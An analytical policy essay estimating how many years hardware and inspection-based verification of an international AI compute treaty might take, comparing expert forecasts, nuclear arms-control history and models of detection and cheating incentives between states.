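Governments have rejected far less demanding inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two countries disagreed about other things too, and the talks failed. The treaty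 they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such intrusive verification.

Daley thinks the problem could be worse for AI. Inspectors who see more can give their governments more assurance, but they also learn more secrets, and better AI tools will help them draw conclusions from what they see. Those secrets may be most valuable to the country in the lead. China may have its own reasons to refuse. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

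One reply is to design inspections that reveal very little. Fist gave the example of CargoScan, an American X-ray system that inspectors used at Soviet missile factories to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. It measured the diameter of missiles leaving by rail, which was enough to identify the banned type without exposing other parts of the design. An inspector who matches a chip's serial number to a register also learns almost nothing about the model running on it. This reply works well for Fist's location checks but is less convincing for MIRI's draft, under which inspectors would verify what the chips were doing.

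A state could also admit inspectors to its declared sites and train its secret model somewhere else. Iraq did something similar while it belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret weapons programme. Egan explained that the IAEA had been checking only the sites Iraq declared, and later gained stronger powers to look elsewhere. She takes this as evidence that an imperfect system can improve. But the discovery came only after a war, and a state with enough hidden chips could train a forbidden model in a few months.

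Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips using intelligence work, whistleblowers, sales records, electricity data and surprise inspections of suspicious sites. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without its consent, including satellite images and infrared sensors. Egan said that very large clusters are fairly easy to find now because their owners have had little reason to hide them. That would change under a treaty. These methods seem adequate for finding a hidden site with 100,000 chips, which needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, but much less adequate for finding one with 2,000.

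Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by switching data centres off. Verifying that a building is using almost no electricity is much easier than finding out what a busy one is computing. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then allow the data centres to reopen. IFP likewise expects that a reliable agreement today would require large-scale inspections or shutdowns.

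A shutdown is therefore the strongest check that states could have within a year, but it would be enormously disruptive because the same data centres run the AI services that businesses and the public use every day. Governments might accept that disruption in an emergency, but probably not for a treaty that is meant to last.

### Why some people want a system so soon

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI developers appealed to the US government in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures by early August.

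The signatories asked for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, not for an immediate slowdown. They worried mainly that AI systems would start designing their successors faster than people could understand or control them. Any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

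Fist said that many people at the leading companies expect AI capable of this kind of self-improvement within 18 months of the interview, or by about February 2028. New chips would arrive too late, since even Fist's minimum schedule of two years from August 2026 runs to August 2028. A 12-month programme of inspections that began in January 2027 would be ready just before the deadline.

The deadline is uncertain. Altman has set March 2028 as OpenAI's target for a true automated researcher, which is close to what the employees expect. IFP also cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI progress. The case for a brittle system is strongest if the employees are right, but a chip design that takes three or four years could still be useful if METR's date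 is right.

Very few people are working on the problem. Fist, who believes he has dealt with nearly everyone on the engineering side, puts their number at under 50. IFP gives a figure of barely 50 worldwide, by optimistic measures. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting that May of more than 100 researchers and engineers, but the meeting covered several neighbouring fields, so many of them probably work mostly on other things. Petrie and Aarne's development plan alone would occupy 50 people for ten months to almost two years. Fist thinks the field could grow quickly because thousands of people already do related work, such as testing whether chips resist tampering.

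### What the Institute for Progress proposes

IFP published its response after the letter. It recommends a public-private consortium to develop verification technology, led partly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office. According to Fist, CAISI has about 30 staff and a budget of about $15 million. IFP wants it to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year.

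The consortium would decide what governments need to verify and by when. IFP gives no deadlines for its own proposals, so they cannot serve as a separate estimate of how long verification will take. They do show which work its researchers think has to come first:

- **Test sites.** Engineers need AI hardware that they are allowed to take apart and break. One modern server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions, and wants AI and cloud companies to donate equipment.
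- **Prizes.** Small competitions would reward progress on clearly defined problems, such as identifying a chip's work from telemetry when its owner is trying to hide it. Another would be for faster zero-knowledge proofs. An earlier series of prizes, worth over $4 million in total, made this kind of cryptography between 2 and 11 times faster on average, depending on the category.
- **A cheating contest.** Each team would get a small cluster and sign mock treaties with the others. Teams could win prizes by breaking a treaty without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.
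- **A fully verifiable data centre.** This would bring the separate devices together and test whether they work on real AI jobs at a reasonable cost. IFP expects to need several pilot versions.

Fist suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could start by verifying each other's data centres. This would be useful practice because the companies are rivals with secrets to protect. It would be easier than verifying a treaty, since both companies are subject to American law and neither has a foreign intelligence service working for it.

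IFP says its cheating contest has a similar limit, since it could not match what the best state attackers would do against a real agreement. It therefore wants American intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data centre. IFP accepts that American leadership could reduce foreign confidence, but thinks speed probably matters more than getting other countries' support at the start. Egan puts more weight on involving independent experts from other countries early, because each side will doubt tests the other ran alone.

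## The case for a decade or more

The longest estimates are for developing chips that can protect themselves from a state that lets no inspectors in. One independent forecaster added up the stages of that work and got six to 12 years from early 2026. Almost all forecasts of a decade are made this way, so the individual stages are worth examining.

### How the sum reaches 12 years

The forecaster started with CNAS's estimate that a fully tamper-proof chip would take four to eight years to develop, and subtracted about a year for progress since 2024. Replacing the chips in all major data centres then adds three to five years. A shorter route is to retrofit tamper-evident devices and have inspectors visit occasionally. Either route might take a year longer, because chipmakers will probably wait for governments to draft a policy before committing fully.

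| | Tamper-proof chips | Retrofits and inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | 3–7 years | 1–4 years |
| Replacing or retrofitting chips | 3–5 years | 2–4 years |
| Total | 6–12 years | 3–8 years |
| Total with a year for policy | 7–13 years | 4–9 years |
| Finish, counted from early 2026 | 2033–2039 | 2030–2035 |

The forecaster's dates, 2038 and 2034, are a year earlier than the stages add up to. They are also when the work could be finished with ample funding and cooperative chipmakers, and no one has both now.

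The subtracted year is hard to justify. CNAS assumed that the leading chip firms would do the work, but most of the effort on tamper protection since 2024 has come from small companies and research groups. The forecaster admits being quite uncertain about the subtraction. Without it, the estimate is 7 to 13 years, before any allowance for policy.

The replacement stage includes a large safety margin. The forecaster assumed that the world's AI computing power grows 1.65-fold a year. At that rate, new chips would match the whole existing stock in about 1.4 years. The rest of the three to five years allows for slower production, delivery and installation. With the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, new chips would match the old stock in about nine months. But unless their owners scrapped them, the old chips would still provide 22% of all computing power after three years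 of 1.65-fold growth, and 8% after five.

The estimate for the shorter route seems to include some work twice. Its two to four years for retrofitting come from Petrie and Aarne, whose range already covers designing the processor and enclosure. Adding another one to four years for development makes this route look slower than their plan implies.

### Whether replacement has to wait

If the protection is built into the chip, any chip made before the protective hardware is ready will need replacing, so development and replacement have to happen mostly in sequence. They can overlap if engineers finish the hardware first, because the parties can update a flexHEG's checks after the device is in service. Suppose development takes seven years and replacement takes five. If engineers finish the hardware after four years, replacement could start then, and the programme would finish in year nine instead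 of year 12.

This saves three years only if the hardware withstands attack. If a red team broke the enclosure in year six, all the chips made in the previous two years would have the same flaw. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, those chips would provide 84% of the world's total computing power. Even with 1.5-fold growth, they would provide 56%. Replacement would have to start over, with a much larger stock of chips to replace.

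Governments could reduce this risk by installing tamper-evident devices first and relying on inspectors while engineers worked on tamper-proof chips. The forecaster favours this kind of gradual approach, which could bring a treaty into operation several years earlier. The treaty would still depend on access to data centres until the tamper-proof chips arrived.

### Who forecasts a decade

Explicit forecasts of a decade or more are rare. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), experts disagree about whether hardware checks between rival states are feasible at all. The optimists think two years and tens of millions of dollars would be enough to reach production at scale, while the pessimists expect "total impossibility". The brief does not name the pessimists or give their reasons. The board itself expected sophisticated on-chip checks to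 take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's chips.

Ansari comes closer to a decade, estimating "6 to 8+ years" for the mechanisms a treaty would need most. This estimate is also a sum. It adds four years of deployment to CNAS's 18 months to four years of development, which gives 5.5 to eight years before rounding. Counted from April 2026, the rounded range runs from 2032 to 2034 or later.

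Ansari's greater worry is that governments will lose the power to require the hardware in every advanced chip, which they have only while a few manufacturers make nearly all of those chips. Ansari thinks this power could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. A 12-year programme might therefore never finish, because by then some states could make advanced chips without the hardware.

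Ansari also quotes two longer periods from Belfield, who has proposed an AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Belfield accepts that building the institutions might take "years or decades", and reports that most assessments put China's independence in advanced chips years if not decades away. Neither period is for verification hardware.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that effective verification is impossible. Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. One of their reasons is that the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the essay containing that argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. They also argue that companies keep their models secret, that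 China would cheat, and that governments already fail to enforce export controls on chips.

Their point about the legal brief is a serious problem for a treaty on how people use AI. It matters much less for a cap on training or a rule on where chips may be located, since an inspector can check either without judging what a model is for. Their expectation that China would cheat is an argument against signing a treaty, but we can't use it to estimate how long the engineering would take.

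Verification could also take a decade because serious work may not start soon. A six-year programme that began in 2030 would finish in 2036. Hardware security for AI is expensive to develop and earns little revenue, so chipmakers have had little commercial reason to hurry. The forecaster gives about a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only about 15% without any push from governments. The forecaster says both figures are largely intuition, but the gap between them suggests that government action matters at least as much as the engineering.

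### How long nuclear verification took

The history of nuclear arms control is the best reason to expect a long wait. One verification tool was ready in about two years, another took decades, and a third has not been used in any treaty.

The US government began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959. The test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because inspections were contentious. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, then spent years arguing about how accurately they could measure an explosion from seismic data. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The 1974 treaty took effect in 1990, 16 years after they signed it and 31 years after Vela began.

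A complete ban on nuclear tests needed a worldwide network of sensors. Daley notes that the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and by early 1990 American inspectors had CargoScan, an X-ray scanner, working at a Soviet missile factory. Engineers could work this quickly because industry already used powerful X-ray machines and the inspectors needed only a simple measurement.

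**Warhead confirmation.** A warhead gives off radiation that can prove it is real, but a detailed reading also reveals how it is built. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would take the reading but display only a pass or a fail. Both sides had to be sure that its electronics would not reveal the design or display a false result. No arms-control treaty has used such a device.

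A compute treaty could need tools like all of these. A network tap at the edge of a data centre resembles CargoScan, because it uses mature equipment to check what leaves a known building. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is more like the warhead device, because it handles secrets and both governments must trust its electronics. The audit facility for recomputation falls between the two, because it also handles secrets but each side can use its own computers. Going by the nuclear record alone, two or three years would be reasonable for the taps, and ten years could be optimistic for the processor.

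The record also includes long delays that had little to do with engineering. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) accepts that technology sometimes limited nuclear verification but argues that domestic and international politics were the main obstacle. The 16 years between the 1974 treaty's signing and its entry into force are therefore a poor guide to how long the engineering takes, though they may indicate how long governments need.

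Countries also adopted nuclear treaties before verification tools were perfect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how each of the strongest verification systems grew out of a weaker one. For example, inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Inspections then expanded quickly. Scher and colleagues note that START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons, involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

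The strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, although they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Their weaker predecessors missed secret nuclear facilities several times. In each case, the state gave up its weapons programme or others discovered it before it produced a weapon.

### A standard that keeps rising

Even if the engineering goes well, governments may not agree that it is finished. Daley draws three warnings from arms control that explain why.

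The first problem is that inspections can double as spying, which makes states wary of inspectors. Missile silos are easy to count from a distance. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who enters the plant to find out will also see how any legitimate business there works. A training cluster is large and visible like a silo, but the same chips may serve companies, scientists and intelligence agencies, so checking how they are used could expose that work too.

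Second, AI makes spying easier, even from routine data. Regular reports on how many chips are working could show how reliable a country's computing power is, or how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A state also has to consider what a rival might learn from the same records in ten years, with much better AI.

The third warning is that science cannot settle how much verification is adequate. During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so each side could emphasise the assumptions that supported its case.

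Together, these problems can keep raising the standard that verification has to meet. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require even more access. Engineers could meet the original standard after four years, only to find that the governments no longer consider it sufficient.

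Daley proposes agreeing in advance what each device may reveal and letting the inspected state confirm that it reveals nothing else. Scientists from both sides would also test the equipment in short cycles, instead of a 20-year programme, before their governments' positions hardened. Daley expects this to slow the problem but not remove it.

### Why confidence takes longer than construction

A defender has to find and close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Closing a gap can make a device bigger and harder to build. For instance, Ansari doubts that Petrie's limit of 40,000 transistors per security block leaves enough room for circuits that detect voltage attacks and hide secrets from an attacker who measures power use.

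Some security flaws appear only after years of use. Intel introduced SGX, a trusted execution environment for ordinary processors, in 2015. Researchers broke its protections with the Foreshadow attack in 2018, Plundervolt in 2019 and SGAxe in 2020.

A state might want decades of testing before it trusts a device. If successful attacks occur at a steady average rate, and experts attack the device for *T* years without success, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*T* a year. After two years, they could rule out only rates above about 1.5 successful attacks a year. To be equally confident that attacks would succeed less than once a decade on average, they would need about 30 years without a success.

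Ten equally good teams could do the same amount of testing in three years, as long as they tried different attacks and reported what they found. But rival states would probably keep their findings secret, so years without a published attack would be weak evidence that the device was secure.

AI could shorten the search for flaws in software and chip designs. Dodge and Hochberg mention that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The fact that experts missed this flaw for decades supports a longer estimate, while the model's success in finding it supports a shorter one.

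The chips may not be the weakest part of a treaty. Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it in the part of the system that is easiest to evade, because a sensible cheat will choose that part. If a treaty had a 95% chance of catching secret training in declared data centres and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheating state would hide its chips. The real chance of detection would then be about 20%, and spending another five years raising the 95% to 99% would barely change it.

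In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as smaller clusters become dangerous, inspectors will lose control of hidden chips first. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention went to monitoring declared sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres that house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large facilities.

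This gap could grow while engineers work on the chips. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a violation that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four. Satellites already reach the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 chips. A perfect chip that arrives in 2038 would do nothing about a small cluster of older chips hidden in 2028. Adding further layers of verification therefore helps most if some of them are designed to find hidden chips.

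### How likely detection has to be

Supporters of adopting a treaty sooner reply that checks can deter cheating without being certain to catch it, as long as detection is likely enough to make cheating look too risky.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how likely in a model of two countries that could each break an agreement secretly. A cheat has a limited period in which to succeed, and monitoring finds violations at a steady average rate. If the cheat needs *w* months and the average time to a finding is *T* months, then:

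chance of detection = 1 − *e*^(−*w*/*T*)

In the paper's example, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches about 32%. Detection then takes 31 months on average, which implies that the cheating itself takes about a year. Monitoring could therefore deter a country even if it would usually be too slow to catch that country cheating.

The difficulty is that a cheat who tries anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Countries that can't tolerate this have to find violations much sooner:

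| Highest acceptable chance that a cheat succeeds | Average time to a finding | Monitoring rate, compared with the deterrence level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 68% | 31 months | 1 |
| 50% | 17 months | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 7 months | 4.2 times |
| 10% | 5 months | 6 times |
| 5% | 4 months | 7.8 times |

More monitoring is also more expensive and exposes more secrets. The model therefore has an upper limit on monitoring, because neither country will join if the expense and lost secrecy outweigh what it gains from the agreement. Faster detection can make cheating less attractive but still prevent the treaty from being signed. Even when the model's conditions for cooperation are met, the two countries may continue to race because each may expect the other to.

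The result depends heavily on how long cheating takes. If a state needs two months instead of 12, monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to find a violation has only about a 6% chance of catching it in time. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days, so two months is realistic for some violations. Daley similarly argues that a system that discovers a forbidden model after someone has trained and copied it reveals the violation too late to serve as a warning.

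Aarne and Petrie approach the question from the cheat's side. In one of their examples, a state would break an agreement only if it thought its odds of winning the resulting AI race were at least three to one. Their assumptions are that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and that an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, the break-even chance of winning, *p*, comes from:

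*p* × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1

This gives *p* = 74%. Verification then only has to give the other side enough warning to bring the cheater's chances below 74%, which Aarne and Petrie think a flexHEG could plausibly do.

A more ambitious or less frightened government would cheat at worse odds. If it valued winning three times as much as the agreement and put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, it would cheat with only a 34% chance of success. Daley thinks a large lead in AI might give a country a lasting and decisive advantage, in which case the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring. Nuclear treaties relied partly on both sides accepting that neither could win, and nobody knows whether that is true of AI.

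Panda and McKeon advise negotiators against planning for the worst case. They recognise that this is hard when the stakes are high, since fear of a Soviet first strike never entirely left American planning. Their advice suits a treaty in which one undetected violation would be damaging but survivable. It is harder to accept if a single secret training run could produce a system that nobody can control, because the treaty would then exist to prevent the worst case.

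Not everyone who fears that outcome insists on tamper-proof chips. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, plan for covert attackers and use CNAS's estimate of two to five years for ideal hardware, with weaker but possibly workable versions available in months. They can accept this lower standard because their treaty keeps inspectors in the data centres. A government that won't admit inspectors, or expects its rival to expel them, has a much better reason to wait for tamper-proof chips.

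## Estimates compared on one scale, and the assumptions that separate them

The table below groups the main estimates by the setting in which verification must work: cooperative (nobody tries hard to defeat it), inspected (inspectors can look for covert tampering) and uninspected (it must hold without inspectors). The longest estimate, six to 12 years, is the independent forecast in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*. Figures are in years, and a dash means the source gives no separate figure or condition.

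| Estimate | Finish line | Attacker | Clock starts when | Development | Deployment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, January 2024 (firmware) | Cooperative | Minimal | Chipmakers begin | Months | — | — |
| Fist, Center for Humane Technology, August 2026 (today's chips) | Cooperative, plus inspectors | Not a determined state | Governments act | — | — | 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 (Plan A's monitoring) | Inspected | Covert state | — | 1–2 | — | — |
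| Lucid Computing, 2026 (16 chips) | Inspected, small scale | Hired red team | Project begins | 1.5 | — | — |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 (retrofit) | Inspected | State spending billions | Crash effort begins | — | — | 1–3 |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 (new chips) | Inspected | State spending billions | Crash effort begins | — | Over 1 | 2–5 |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 (retrofit) | Inspected | Covert state | Team has funding | — | — | 2–4 |
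| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 (new chips) | Inspected | Covert state | Chipmakers begin | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 |
| CNAS, January 2024 (physical security) | Probably inspected | Covert | Chipmakers begin | 1.5–4 | — | — |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, early 2026 (retrofit) | Inspected | Covert | Full funding arrives | 1–4 | 2–4 | 3–8 |
| Ansari, April 2026 (new chips) | Inspected | State | Chipmakers begin | 1.5–4 | 4 | 6–8+ |
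| CNAS, January 2024 (ideal chip) | Uninspected | Open | Chipmakers begin | 4–8 | — | — |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, early 2026 (tamper-proof chip) | Uninspected | Open state | Full funding arrives | 3–7 | 3–5 | 6–12 |
| Institute for Progress (mature prototype) | — | — | Programme begins | 3 | — | — |
| Fist, August 2026 (new chips) | — | — | Design is finished | None left | At least 2 | At least 2 |
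| Egan, August 2026 (hardened devices) | — | Very capable state | — | Well over 1 | — | — |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2025 | — | Rival states | — | — | — | A few (experts range from 2 to never) |

### Which disagreements disappear

The sources nearly agree on how long retrofits with inspectors would take. The independent forecast gives a range of three to eight years, but it seems to count some development twice. Without the double counting, its range is two to four years. Two years then falls within every retrofit range in the table, and within Plan A's range.

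These ranges still cover different amounts of work. Plan A's leaves out installation and perhaps red-team attacks, and Petrie and Aarne's leaves out the attacks. Scher and Thiergart's includes some testing, because they thought engineers could design and test one version of the device in under two years before retrofitting it. If each missing stage takes a year, which is a guess, all three ranges include three years: three to four for Plan A's monitoring, three to five for Petrie and Aarne's retrofit, and still one to three for Scher and Thiergart's.

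The estimates for new chips are further apart, mostly because they allow different amounts of time for deployment. If deployment takes only one year, Petrie and Aarne's total is in line with Scher and Thiergart's two to five years, and Ansari's falls to 2.5 to five. The forecast for tamper-proof chips falls to between four and eight years, but remains longer than the others because it assumes an attacker who works in the open.

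Two real disagreements remain. One is about how many old chips a treaty can tolerate, which is mostly a political choice. The other is about whether anyone can build a chip that withstands unsupervised attack by a state. CNAS estimated that this would take four to eight years, whereas *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that full protection will arrive soon, "if ever". Adjusting the other columns does not reconcile these two views.

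The agreement on the rest is weaker evidence than it looks. Ansari and the independent forecast both take their development figures from CNAS. Aarne and Fist co-wrote the CNAS paper, and Aarne also helped write the flexHEG report. Aarne, Scher and Egan all contributed to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The field is small, so its members have probably influenced one another's numbers, and a mistake in CNAS's original judgement would affect much of the table.

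### Whether inspectors get in

Admitting inspectors probably saves more time than any other choice. By CNAS's figures, development takes 2.5 to 4 years less if the hardware only has to reveal tampering. In the independent forecast, the whole programme is 3 to 4 years shorter, or 4 to 8 without the double counting.

Giving inspectors more access can save more time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them about their projects and examine the equipment by hand. It argues that these simple methods together would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart also thought that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and putting up cameras immediately. Neither method needs a new chip, which is why Fist can talk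 about a system within 12 months.

The saving lasts only while the inspectors stay. If a state might expel them after three years, its rivals have to decide whether to start the longer programme in case it does.

### Whether chipmakers help

For a retrofit, the chipmakers' help is worth about a year, judging by the gap between Petrie and Aarne's estimate and Scher and Thiergart's.

Development of features inside the chip can't begin until the chipmaker takes part. Petrie and Aarne point out that an outside group would need the company's proprietary designs. Fist says that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of those, so one or two companies could speed up or block most of the work.

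Location checks show how long reluctance can last. Almost three years passed between CNAS's paper and Nvidia's compulsory tracking. If the engineering needed six months, other factors accounted for more than two of those years.

### What happens to the old chips

In Petrie and Aarne's two routes, engineers either retrofit the old chips or wait for new ones to displace them. Retrofitting is 1.7 to 3.9 years faster, but it is less secure, because someone could detach the device and a state could divert some chips before the retrofit team reached them. Building the guarantee processor into the chip would remove the second risk, because every chip would leave the factory with one.

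MIRI's draft treaty proposes gathering the old chips into monitored sites, which avoids the wait for new hardware. The schedule then depends on how quickly states can find and move servers and how much of the work they let inspectors see.

States could also scrap the old chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* calls this very expensive but possibly the only option if nearly all computing power needs strong protection. At the current rate of growth, new chips would match the old ones' total computing power after about nine months. Scrapping the old chips then would save roughly two to three years compared with waiting for them to become useless at the frontier. It would also immediately halve the world's AI computing power, though a government that already wanted a slowdown might accept that.

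### Which stages can overlap

Manufacturing network taps while the red team is still attacking them might save a year. Replacing old chips while engineers finish the updatable checks might shorten the longest forecast from 12 years to nine.

More money cannot shorten all of the research. Scher and Thiergart warn that some of it needs a lot of "serial time", meaning that each step depends on the result of the one before. The projects they say have to start early include flexHEGs, tracking existing chips, and computing facilities that both sides trust.

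Chip release schedules can also add delay. Nvidia appears to introduce a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, so a team that finishes its security feature a month too late for one architecture could wait one or two years for the next. The same amount of engineering can therefore lead to quite different dates, which may partly explain why the published ranges are wide.

### When the money arrives

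If governments waited to fund the work until they signed a treaty in January 2029, they would finish two years later than if they had started in January 2027. The independent forecast allows less time for policy, about one year.

Early work could also make a treaty more likely. The same forecast gives about a 15% chance that the United States and China sign an AI treaty involving verification hardware by 2030, rising to about 30% if tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029. The hardware may not cause all of this increase, because if it has been built by then, governments have probably already become more interested in a treaty.

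Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes faster development of verification technology among measures for governments to take now. Funding it before a treaty is risky because engineers don't yet know which rule they will have to verify. Amodo is asking companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules and others only one. A range of schemes could use network taps, power monitors and methods of proving that a memory is empty, so these are safer investments than a detailed system for checking one rule.

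### How long the attacks last

None of the estimates includes a recommended duration for red-team testing. Egan says only that defending a device against one of the world's most sophisticated attackers takes a lot of time and experimentation.

The cost of testing depends mainly on how long a repair takes. Suppose each version of a device has a probability *q* of containing a serious flaw that the red team finds, and that a repaired version is no safer than the last. The expected number of repairs is:

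*q* / (1 − *q*)

Engineers should expect one repair if *q* is 50% and three if it is 75%. Fixing a tap might take six months, so testing would add six months to a year and a half. Fixing a chip takes at least two years on Fist's schedule, so the same number of repairs would add at least two to six years.

Later versions should be safer, so the true figures may be lower. But the comparison gives a good reason to keep complicated security functions out of the AI chip for as long as possible, even if a built-in version would eventually be stronger.

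### Whether the treaty covers China's own chips

A treaty between the United States and China has to cover chips that Nvidia did not design. If Chinese companies worked on the security features at the same time as Nvidia, their work would add little to the schedule. If they started only after Nvidia's design was complete, they might need another one to four years, going by Petrie and Aarne's estimate for changing the leading designs.

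Petrie and Aarne think retrofits may be especially important for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. Taps have a similar advantage because they read network traffic from any make of chip. Recomputation is harder, since a different make of chip may need new software and run the job less efficiently. If reruns took ten times as much computing as the original work, an audit facility with 1% of a data centre's computing power could still recheck 0.1% of its jobs. For a data centre that runs 10 million jobs a day, that is 10,000 reruns, over three times the number needed for a 95% chance of catching a state that fakes one job in 1,000.

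According to the independent forecast, China's chip industry may catch up before the hardware is ready. Chinese companies would then adopt the design only if their own government wanted them to, and no one can estimate from engineering alone how long that would take.

### How 1.5 years becomes 13

The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with the middle of Plan A's range and changes one assumption in each row. Work begins in January 2027 unless otherwise noted.

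| Assumption | Years added | Total | Finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors guard taps and recomputation equipment, and installation happens during development | — | 1.5 | Mid-2028 |
| A red team finds a serious flaw, which takes a year to repair and retest | 1 | 2.5 | Mid-2029 |
| Installation waits until testing ends | 1 | 3.5 | Mid-2030 |
| States refuse inspectors, so the treaty needs tamper-proof chips | 3.5 | 7 | Start of 2034 |
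| Old chips have to stop mattering, instead of just becoming a minority | 2 | 9 | Start of 2036 |
| Funding starts only after states sign a treaty in January 2029 | 2 | 11 | Start of 2038 |
| Chinese chip designers finish two years after the American ones | 2 | 13 | Start of 2040 |

The row about inspectors replaces the whole technical programme with one that allows six years to develop and test a tamper-proof chip, the middle of CNAS's range, and one year for the new chips to provide most of the world's computing power. The next row raises the second period to three years, near the lower end of Petrie and Aarne's range.

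The order matters because some assumptions add time only in combination with others. Taps work with old chips and, with some extra software, with Chinese ones, so if inspectors were there to guard the taps, the rows about old chips and Chinese designers would add little or nothing. Refusing inspectors therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 11.5 extra years in this example, although its own row shows only 3.5. If inspectors were admitted but every other delay still applied, the system would be ready in 5.5 years, in mid-2032.

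### AI as an engineer

None of the forecasts in the table quantifies how much time AI would save. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* comes closest. It cautions that its dates assume fairly normal circumstances and that highly capable AI might speed up the work considerably.

Petrie and Aarne's plan gives a rough way to fill the gap. Software and mathematics make up about half the labour. If AI sped up that work fourfold and did nothing for the rest, total labour would fall by 37.5%, and a four-year programme would take 2.5 years if labour were the only constraint. Even if AI did that work instantly, half the labour would remain.

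The limit is stricter for new chips. AI could speed up their design, but Fist's two years begin only once the design is finished.

AI could be particularly useful for formal proof, in which a computer checks every step of an argument that a design meets its specification. Suppose engineers want to know that a network tap hashes all the data it receives. They write this requirement as a mathematical statement, an AI system searches for a proof, and a separate program checks it, so the engineers do not have to trust the AI. The method suits taps and guarantee processors because they contain little logic.

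*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on AI-discovered attacks, cautions that machine-checked proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that human experts often have to check the formulation. Even a correct proof about the tap's logic would not show that technicians had connected the tap to every cable. It would also not rule out an attack that disturbed the chip's voltage, unless the engineers had included voltage in their model.

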